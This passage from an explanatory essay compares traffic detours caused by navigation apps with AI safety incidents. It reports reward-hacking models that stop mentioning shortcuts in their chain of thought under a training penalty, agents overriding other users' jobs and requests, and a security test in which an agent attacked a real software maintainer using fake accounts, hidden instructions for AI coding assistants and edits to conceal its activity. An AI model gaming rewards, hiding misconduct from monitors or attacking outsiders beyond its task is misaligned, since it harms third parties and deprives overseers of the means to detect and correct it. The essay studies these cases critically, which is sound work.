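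The Los Angeles study assumed that drivers without apps kept to the big roads, so apps could only push traffic onto small ones. For the Italian cities, Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that these drivers already had a rough idea of the quickest routes, including back streets. They also requested routes based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so their results offer little evidence about sudden detours around a jam, which are what residents usually complain about. The Los Angeles model is probably the better guide to towns beside a congested highway, though much of its result follows from its assumption about drivers without apps.

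### What happened on real roads

Cabannes looked for the effect in sensor data from the I-210 highway near Los Angeles. At one exit in Arcadia, the typical number of cars leaving the highway at rush hour tripled between 2014 and 2017. Between 2014 and 2015, rush-hour trips on alternative routes became 20 percent slower while the highway's travel time stayed roughly constant. He considers apps the likely cause. The sensors don't record where cars are going or whether an app directed them, so growth in traffic could explain part of the change, though it would not obviously triple the flow at one exit.

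Navigation systems also send drivers off the highway and through Swiss villages when traffic backs up at the Gotthard road tunnel. The extra cars block buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. Residents delivered a petition with more than 3,000 signatures in February 2023. The canton of Uri has since closed ramps and reduced speeds on the highway to discourage detours.

In *Who Breathes the Detour?*, Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas (2026) simulated the resulting air pollution in six of the villages on a busy Saturday in July 2024 and a quiet Wednesday that November. On the busy day, traffic pollution per resident was highest in Wassen, where a highway exit leads straight into the village. In Schattdorf, the largest village, it was about equal on both days because residents' own weekday trips replaced the detour traffic. An ordinary air quality index would have hidden most of these differences,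 since background pollution made up most of every village's score. The simulation omits wind and the shape of the valley, and nobody has checked it against local measurements, so it is more useful for comparing villages than for estimating harm to health.

### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, and drivers have cut through it for decades to avoid the queues. By January 2018, police chief Tom Rowe was blaming apps for sending thousands of cars a day through a borough with 18 officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). That month Leonia closed more than 70 streets to most outsiders every day from 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m. Courthouse News reports that people who lived or worked in Leonia could apply for a yellow tag and other drivers faced a $200 fine.

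Rowe told the Butler Eagle that Waze had updated its app to show the closures. The update may have mattered more than the fine, because the borough's attorney later said that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance, according to News 12 New Jersey. By mid-February, businesses in Leonia were complaining that they had lost customers because of the closures, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018).

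Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia every workday, sued within days. She argued that the closures violated her right to travel on public streets. The state's transportation department joined her, and in August 2018 Judge Bariso struck down the ordinances on the narrower ground that they affected a state road, Grand Avenue, without the state's approval. Leonia also had to tell the app companies that the streets were open.

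That October, Leonia asked the judge to suspend his ruling. Bariso (2018) refused in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, writing that residents were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier" and that the drivers passing through would suffer more. He reasoned that residents had put up with heavy traffic for years, which takes little account of any recent increase caused by apps. He didn't discuss noise or accidents, although Cabannes notes that Leonia had reported a death on one of its roads. But the borough had not claimed any specific harm in its request, so he had little to weigh.

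Leonia passed revised ordinances and won an appeal in 2020, when the court found that the state had not investigated them adequately, according to CBS News' *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*. The state investigated further and rejected them again. The closures failed in April 2022, when the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld the second rejection in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The state's traffic counts indicated that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge were not causing Leonia's rush-hour traffic. Leonia had relied heavily on a report from 1998 and had not supplied the required statement from an engineer.

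The counts weaken Leonia's case but do not rule out that apps had an effect. They cover drivers who leave a highway, but commuters from nearby towns, like Rosa, could cut through Leonia without using a highway. The evidence described in the ruling also does not distinguish drivers who were following an app from those who already knew the way.

Fremont, California, tried to make its shortcuts less attractive instead. It added stop signs and speed bumps, restricted turns at rush hour and changed the timing of traffic lights. If the local route is slower, an app that selects the quickest route will recommend it less often, and the city doesn't need the company's cooperation. The drawback is that the speed bumps also slow residents.

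### In defense of the apps

Apps can save drivers time and fuel. In a simulation of Salt Lake City, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) found that drivers who followed the app's directions cut their travel time by 6.5 percent and their emissions by 1.7 percent. Cornacchia and colleagues found that some services cut emissions in Milan by 19 to 22 percent when everyone used them in heavy traffic. In Rome, however, emissions rose by 9 percent when everyone used Bing Maps. These figures cover drivers or a whole city, so conditions on a single street could get much worse even when the overall figure improves.

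Rosa's argument that public streets are open to everyone is harder to answer. Leonia's residents also drive through other towns, and it is not obvious that they are entitled to quiet streets when that quiet depended on outsiders not knowing the way. Closing streets may also push the traffic into the next town, as Oceanside's southern neighbors feared its groins would deprive their beaches of sand. New Jersey law requires a town to notify its neighbors before it adopts a traffic rule that affects their roads.

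But a right to use a street does not settle who should bear the consequences. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists road repairs, danger outside schools and blocked access to hospitals among the effects of detours that sometimes save a negligible amount of time. Rowe asked only that apps get better at checking whether a road is suitable for through traffic.

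For six months in ten US cities, Google Research had Google Maps alternate between its normal directions and a version that steered some drivers away from congested stretches. The alternative routes had to take a similar amount of time and use similar types of road, which should limit detours from highways onto residential streets. Speeds on the targeted stretches rose by about 2 percent. The experiment widened the app's objective from one driver's trip to traffic across the city, but the reported measures were still speed and fuel.

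### When each person has an AI agent

AI agents can crowd onto the same road too. In an experiment described in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between two roads. When the numerical traffic reports were replaced with a tip and a warning, the same for every agent, they all avoided the recommended road in the next round. This crowded the other road, and the trip took 100 minutes. Travel times later averaged 91 to 96 minutes, compared with 67 to 74 for agents that had switched from the warning to the numbers.

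*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies AI agents that serve different users but share a resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-max. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

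The table gives average scores for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order, in three of the settings. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result, and the third is a success rate.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished work | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added in time | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
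| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked by the deadline and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

The fourth setting was a group food order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents. Separate agents that could not message one another did far worse in some settings. With the computing budget, they reached only 7 and 2 percent of the best result.

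In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better without messaging, possibly because they could still share information through patient notes. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the clinic gap between separate agents and the coordinator nearly vanished when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, at 89.6 percent for separate agents and 89.9 percent for the coordinator.

Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing budget case, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent. Larger teams also used more of the budget on work they never finished, which is new harm. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often gave an urgent patient a later date rather than move a routine appointment. This protected the patient who had the appointment but delayed the urgent patient's care.

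Other behavior was closer to displacement. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because the interference freed budget for more valuable work. In the food and booking setting, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model.

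Some of the failures had simple remedies. An agent could place a group order before it received a message from another user's agent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and bookings with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of the reruns, compared with 46 percent without it. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. That is higher than the coordinator's rate without those instructions, so separate agents do not have to do worse than a coordinator.

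The experiment is a limited guide to real use. A language model helped write every scenario, and the researchers assigned the values used to score the work. Claude models decided whether an agent had obtained consent, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones. The coordinator also received every user's request directly. Real users may not want to share that much with a common agent, and people from different companies may not have one.

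### Who is left out of a wider objective

A coordinator widens the measured region from one user to all of them. The street example shows what this can do for people outside it. Suppose 200 residents also drive on the street each hour:

| Whose time counts | Drivers cutting through | Total minutes saved by drivers | Extra minutes for each resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver's own | 1,500 | 0 | 15 |
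| All drivers' | 750 | 5,625 | 7.5 |
| All drivers' and residents' | 650 | 5,525 | 6.5 |

Coordinating the drivers halves the residents' delay, but only because the drivers happen to want fewer cars on the street for their own sake.

On a different road, coordinating the drivers makes the town worse off. If the highway takes 10 minutes plus one for every 200 cars on it, it still takes 30 minutes when all 4,000 drivers use it. When drivers choose their own routes, 1,000 cut through the town and every trip takes 25 minutes. A planner who minimizes the drivers' total time would send about 170 more through the town, because each car that leaves the highway speeds up everyone still on it. Drivers would save an average of six seconds each, while each resident would lose another 1.7 minutes.

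Widening the objective to all users can remove waste among them, but it still leaves out people who are not users. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, whatever the objective omits remains unprotected. The clinic study went further by counting the routine patient who lost an appointment, but it counted rebooking this patient as a success however late the new appointment was.

Counting everyone in a single total does not fully protect them either. In the last row of the table, residents still lose 6.5 minutes each because the drivers' combined gain is larger. A group score can similarly reward an agent for stopping another user's less valuable job. Coordination can also fail if some users would do better alone. The planner's route through the town takes 2.5 minutes longer than the second highway, and Cornacchia and colleagues note that navigation services cannot force drivers to comply.

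A limit on through traffic would protect residents more directly than adding their lost minutes to the total. In the first example, a cap of 300 cars an hour would cut each resident's delay to three minutes and still save drivers 3,600 minutes, almost two-thirds of the maximum saving. Someone would have to set the cap, and residents would need a say whether or not they use the app.

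## A Google training run that made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts

AI developers often have no separate count of what a model did wrong, whereas a town can count the cars on its streets without the app company's help. Developers therefore also read the reasoning the model writes while it works. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected that reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts much less, but it probably did not take fewer.

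### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their steps before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare this text to working memory. In the standard design for language models, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. On easier tasks a model may not need to write its steps down, but it often does anyway.

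A model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct that is hard to see in the finished work. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases for the developer to block or review. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. But a model can do some of its reasoning internally, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that it is behaving well.

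The value of a model's written reasoning as evidence depends on how developers train the model. In reinforcement learning, they normally score only the final answer, so the reasoning changes only in ways that help produce high-scoring answers. This does not directly discourage a model from writing that it is about to cheat.

### What a penalty encourages

A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a program might return the answers its tests expect without solving the problem. Developers can discourage this by subtracting points. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating in code, uses the formula

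reward = R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is a detector's score for cheating between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

What the detector responds to makes a large difference. Suppose honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time and shortcuts always pass. The average rewards would be:

| What the developer penalizes | Honest attempt | Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | Shortcut not mentioned |
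|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Every shortcut, by 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every shortcut, by 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only mentioned shortcuts, by 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

A penalty on every shortcut works only if it is strong enough that honest work earns more reward than cheating. If the penalty applies only when the model mentions the shortcut, the model does best by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning, however strong the penalty is.

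Experiments support the middle rows of the table. *HACKTRACE* trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, under conditions chosen to make it learn to cheat. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats. Strong penalties based on the study's detector cut that to 1 to 5 percent, but weak ones did not suppress the cheating. Another language model classified which answers were cheats, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

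*Countdown-Code* (2026) applied a fixed penalty whenever it detected a hack. On two sets of programming problems unlike those used in training, the hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 percent and from 14 to 3 percent. The model also kept improving at the real task during training. This method requires detecting hacks, which is easier in a test built for the purpose than in ordinary work.

### What Google measured

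When Google published safety information about its new model, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google analyzed it afterward to estimate what training on the reasoning had done.

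| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61 percent is a fall in how often certain words appeared. A 61 percent fall in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed would not fit the other figures. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model discussed 88.8 openly and left 11.2 unmentioned. If the open ones had fallen by 61 percent, 34.6 would remain. Open shortcuts were 63.6 percent of all shortcuts at the end, so the total would be about 54. Shortcuts would then have fallen by almost half, while the signs of hacking in the solutions rose.

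If the number of shortcuts instead grew in line with those signs of hacking, to 126, then the model mentioned 80 and left about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The estimate is rough because one solution can show several signs of hacking and honest work may show some too. Even so, the penalty does not seem to have reduced the cheating it was meant to stop.

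Google also ran a comparable baseline in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the model's hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording.

The result is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking. The Qwen model learned to cheat without any penalty, so the 26 percent rise might have happened anyway. Settling this would require measuring hacking the same way in the comparison run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

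The immediate harm was to Google, whose staff could learn less from the model's reasoning. A released product with the same behavior could also harm customers who relied on code that passed its tests without working properly.

### An earlier experiment and later accidents

OpenAI researchers had produced a similar result on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor found intent to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this pressure improved the model's behavior, but with too much, the model kept cheating at a significant rate and its reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

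The two cases, one an experiment and the other an accident at a different company, are fairly strong evidence that this kind of penalty can backfire. Neither shows how much pressure it takes to make a large production model's reasoning less informative.

A later accident at OpenAI had a milder result. In some training runs, the language models that graded answers could also see the reasoning. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research examines the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning). Graders that could see the reasoning gave about the same scores as graders that could not. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated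 the training and again found no effect on that measure.

This does not contradict Google's finding, because the reasoning apparently had little effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave, so training would have done little to change it. In Google's run, by contrast, the penalty targeted shortcuts, which the model's reasoning often mentioned.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that the company's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern came from the limits of the measurements. An effect too weak to show up in the graders' scores could still add up over a very large training run. An effect could also suppress only rare statements, such as a mention of a harmful goal, without changing the overall monitoring score. The reviewer estimated a chance of around 3 percent that something like this had happened.

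OpenAI ran experiments in which most of the models were trained on more samples under such pressure than any of its affected releases. Various properties of the reasoning remained intact, but rare admissions of bad goals may respond differently. The reviewer also had to accept some of OpenAI's statements without checking them, because the company does not publish the size of its training runs.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one error exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found its own error after building a system that scans training runs for this problem. A company that decides not to train on reasoning evidently needs a check like this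 to avoid doing so by accident.

### Moving harm and hiding it

Google's case looks like concealment rather than displacement. The shortcuts stayed in the model's solutions, but much of the evidence of them disappeared from the reasoning that a monitor would read, which made the model appear to cheat less. Nothing in the figures suggests that the shortcuts moved to other tasks or began to harm different people.

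A wider survey at Westhampton would therefore show one beach growing while the next one shrank. But checking every solution in Google's run would show shortcuts in the same place as before, with the model writing less about them.

The remedies also differ. Removing the Westhampton groins would have sent sand to the eroding beach. Removing a penalty on reasoning may preserve the warning, but somebody still has to find and discourage the shortcuts.

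Concealment also happens on coasts. Ocean Isle Beach leaves the shore beside its inlet out of its published sand totals, which makes a loss there harder to see but doesn't cause it. The groin may also be depriving that shore of sand, so displacement and concealment can occur in the same place.

Hiding harm can lead to more of it. If a developer sees no shortcuts mentioned in a model's reasoning and so releases a model it would otherwise have fixed, the shortcuts will harm customers. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training favors whatever scores well, and under this penalty a shortcut scores better when the model doesn't mention it.

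### Should developers leave reasoning alone?

Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The practice is close to an existing industry norm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. Korbak and colleagues, including Dragan, also warn about the risk but do not want an unconditional rule.

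The main reason for restraint is that a model's reasoning is useful evidence only while the model gains nothing by changing it. A developer that finds cheating in the reasoning can still act on it, for instance by fixing the faulty test that allowed the shortcut. But Korbak and colleagues note that developers who keep making such repairs over many training runs may gradually favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

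There are, however, good arguments for rewarding sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers, a method called process supervision. It might teach models to reason more safely, and it could help with tasks whose final answers are hard to check. Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both accept that a large improvement in safety could justify making the reasoning somewhat less informative.

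Even when developers leave the reasoning alone, training that makes final answers look good can change it, because the same parts of the model help produce both. Developers also sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on any damage. The Redwood Research reviewer thinks these effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on that mistake.

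The case for training the reasoning is strongest when nobody can reliably judge the result, but that is also when it would be hardest to tell whether the training had improved the model's conduct or only its wording. Google could recognize unmentioned hacks because the solutions contained signs of them. Without those signs, the 61 percent fall in hacking-related words would have looked like progress.

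Restraint therefore seems the better default, at least until a developer can check conduct without relying on the reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses one such check, in which researchers removed the loophole and tested whether the model could still earn its reward. A small model that had learned to copy hints in math problems failed once the hint was missing or wrong. This check works only for known loopholes, so it cannot replace reading the reasoning.

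Commercial pressure could still lead developers to train models to produce tidier reasoning. If customers can read the reasoning, an offensive or alarming passage may embarrass the company, which then has a reason to train such passages away. The Frontier Model Forum therefore declines to recommend publishing reasoning. But if it stays private, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what its monitors found. A regulator enforcing a legal duty to monitor would have to do the same unless the law also gave it access.

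## An AI agent that attacked an outside software project during a security test

Google's model left many of its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrote openly about attacking an outside software project. But it often described the people who ran the project as part of the test, though they were real and had nothing to do with it. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both published their findings in October.

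### The task and the missing safeguards

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated computer network. It succeeded by submitting the correct flag. The instructions put a few machines off limits and encouraged the agent to try other methods if one failed.

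AISI had deliberately removed two safeguards by giving the agents internet access and turning off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes both as common practice, because testers want to know what a capable attacker could do. AISI did not tell the agents to avoid the open internet or manipulating people, and it had no system designed to monitor the runs live.

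AISI notes that the public cannot use the models in this configuration. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited security organizations without the filters built into Fable 5, a related model that is widely available. Some real users may therefore work without one of the two safeguards.

### What the agent did

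AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It then proposed a change to one of them that contained malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software to reach its users. The agent created several fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

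When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. On the morning of July 28, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

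UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. That judgment seems to leave out smaller harms, such as the time a stranger spent dealing with a campaign of deception. AISI also acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

### Replaying the attack

Would better information have stopped Mythos 5? Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that made real people sound simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including these:

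- The agent was on the live internet.
- The maintainer's account was older than the exercise.
- The maintainer was not an authorized target.
- The attack would have consequences for real people.

The model then continued for up to 50 turns. The researchers repeated this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. The attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run.

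The researchers also gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue from such a summary, it could still act as if it had not recognized the harm.

A direct order had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section telling the agent not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. That rate is still worrying for an explicit prohibition, although operators would usually put such a limit in the original instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

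The contrast also suggests another interpretation of the main result, that Mythos 5 may give much more weight to instructions than to information about who will get hurt. The clarified notes still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so the agent had a plan to continue but no instruction to stop, only facts about who would be hurt.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they would call an attack harmful if asked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

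This may be partly because the question brings up harm, which the models often skip. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks included any reasoning about harm. Prompting an agent to consider harm before it acts might therefore help, but probably less once an attack is under way. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. The evidence did not support this. Another model reviewed what the agent had seen and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence of a link in only one.

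### Did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises in which an agent could attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
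| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 almost never went that far. OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring, because a more capable model might get past the obstacles that stopped it. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

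Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well in ordinary use. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

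In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. That exercise had no solution within its permitted scope, which may be why the newer models did so much worse than in AISI's scenarios. Both organizations found an improvement, but its size depended heavily on the test.

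### The score, the setting or the model

Effects on the maintainer did not count toward the score. AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. Mythos 5's behavior in the 100 scenarios fits this explanation, since when something held it back, it was usually a practical obstacle.

But the same score applied to the 34 Mythos 5 runs without unsanctioned actions, and to six other models, only one of which took such actions. In the replays, one clarification stated that taking over the project would not lead to the flag. An agent that wanted only the flag and believed its notes would have dropped the attack.

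The score also measured a finished model. Unlike Google's penalty, which changed its model's wording, the score played no part in training, so it could not have taught Mythos 5 to attack. Rewards during earlier training could have. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish its task, but they lacked the information to check. Anthropic had that information and found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but no increase as training went on. It could not identify a single cause.

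Mythos 5 had some reason to be confused. The target network really was simulated, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the permitted scope. However, AISI found the same conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 percent it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because nobody had authorized the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

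Anthropic changed its mind and reached a similar view. In July it had described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Beliefs may still matter somewhat. In a replay of one of those incidents, which also involved Mythos 5, the model stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real.

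Anthropic called the use of fake identities in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". How fair that is depends partly on whether the model believed it was deceiving a real person or a character in an exercise. The replays add support to Anthropic's judgment, because Mythos 5 continued when its notes included a plain statement that the maintainer was real.

It is less clear how far the problem extends beyond security tests. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models did not work with other agents or hide what they had done. AISI's case was worse on both counts, although that agent also kept to its assigned goal and did not try to break into AISI's other systems. All of this evidence comes from exercises in which the model's task was to break into computers, so it gives little indication of how often an agent would deceive people during office work.

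The best explanation of the evidence is that Mythos 5 often did not change a plan it had already begun, even when it could recognize the harm. The score and the confusing setting made this failure more likely to appear, but neither explains it. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on simulations and the model's own words, and because the researchers who reached it work for the organization that ran the test or the company that built the model. AISI and Anthropic have given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to investigate.

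### The maintainer outside the measured region

The test measured only whether the agent got the flag, so harm to the maintainer fell outside the measured area. The internet connection let that harm reach the maintainer, much as extra cars carried harm into the towns beside congested highways.

Unlike a driver who cuts through a town and may save time by burdening its residents, Mythos 5 gained nothing from the maintainer's trouble. The project had no connection to the exercise, so even a successful attack would probably not have produced the flag. Any harm to the maintainer was therefore new rather than displaced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also fits poorly, because getting the flag and sparing the maintainer did not draw on the same limited resource.

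A jetty deprives the next beach of sand without anyone targeting that beach, whereas Mythos 5 picked out a particular person and tried to manipulate them. A penalty for side effects might have discouraged the manipulation, but a firm rule against deceiving people would address it more directly.

The replays also show that telling an agent about outsiders does not ensure that it gives them weight in its decisions. Mythos 5 had the facts about the maintainer in its notes and attacked anyway.

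UK AISI's main remedy was to control what could pass between its tests and the outside world. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. It also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews. Unlike coastal engineers, who can't stop the waves, testers can disconnect a simulated network from the internet.

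That option is not available for agents whose ordinary work requires the internet, so somebody has to monitor them. Anthropic tested its monitors on its own Mythos 5 incident. Those that review a model's reasoning afterward would have missed it, because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably.

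## Monitoring and liability rules for AI compared with those for coasts

UK AISI chose its own remedies after the Mythos 5 incident, whereas Ocean Isle Beach had to plan for damage to its neighbors before North Carolina would let it build a groin. The European Union and California have begun to place similar duties on AI developers. Their rules are strongest on inspecting AI products and weakest on measuring effects on other people, and neither jurisdiction requires developers to set money aside for repairs.

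### Which rules are in force

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed monitoring rules. Most apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, school admissions or policing, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like GPT and Gemini, and the strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

The EU published amendments to the act on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were missing and national enforcement was not ready, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The main dates are now:

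| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU incident reports for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 |
| EU no-fault liability for defective software | December 9, 2026 |
| EU monitoring and incident reports for high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

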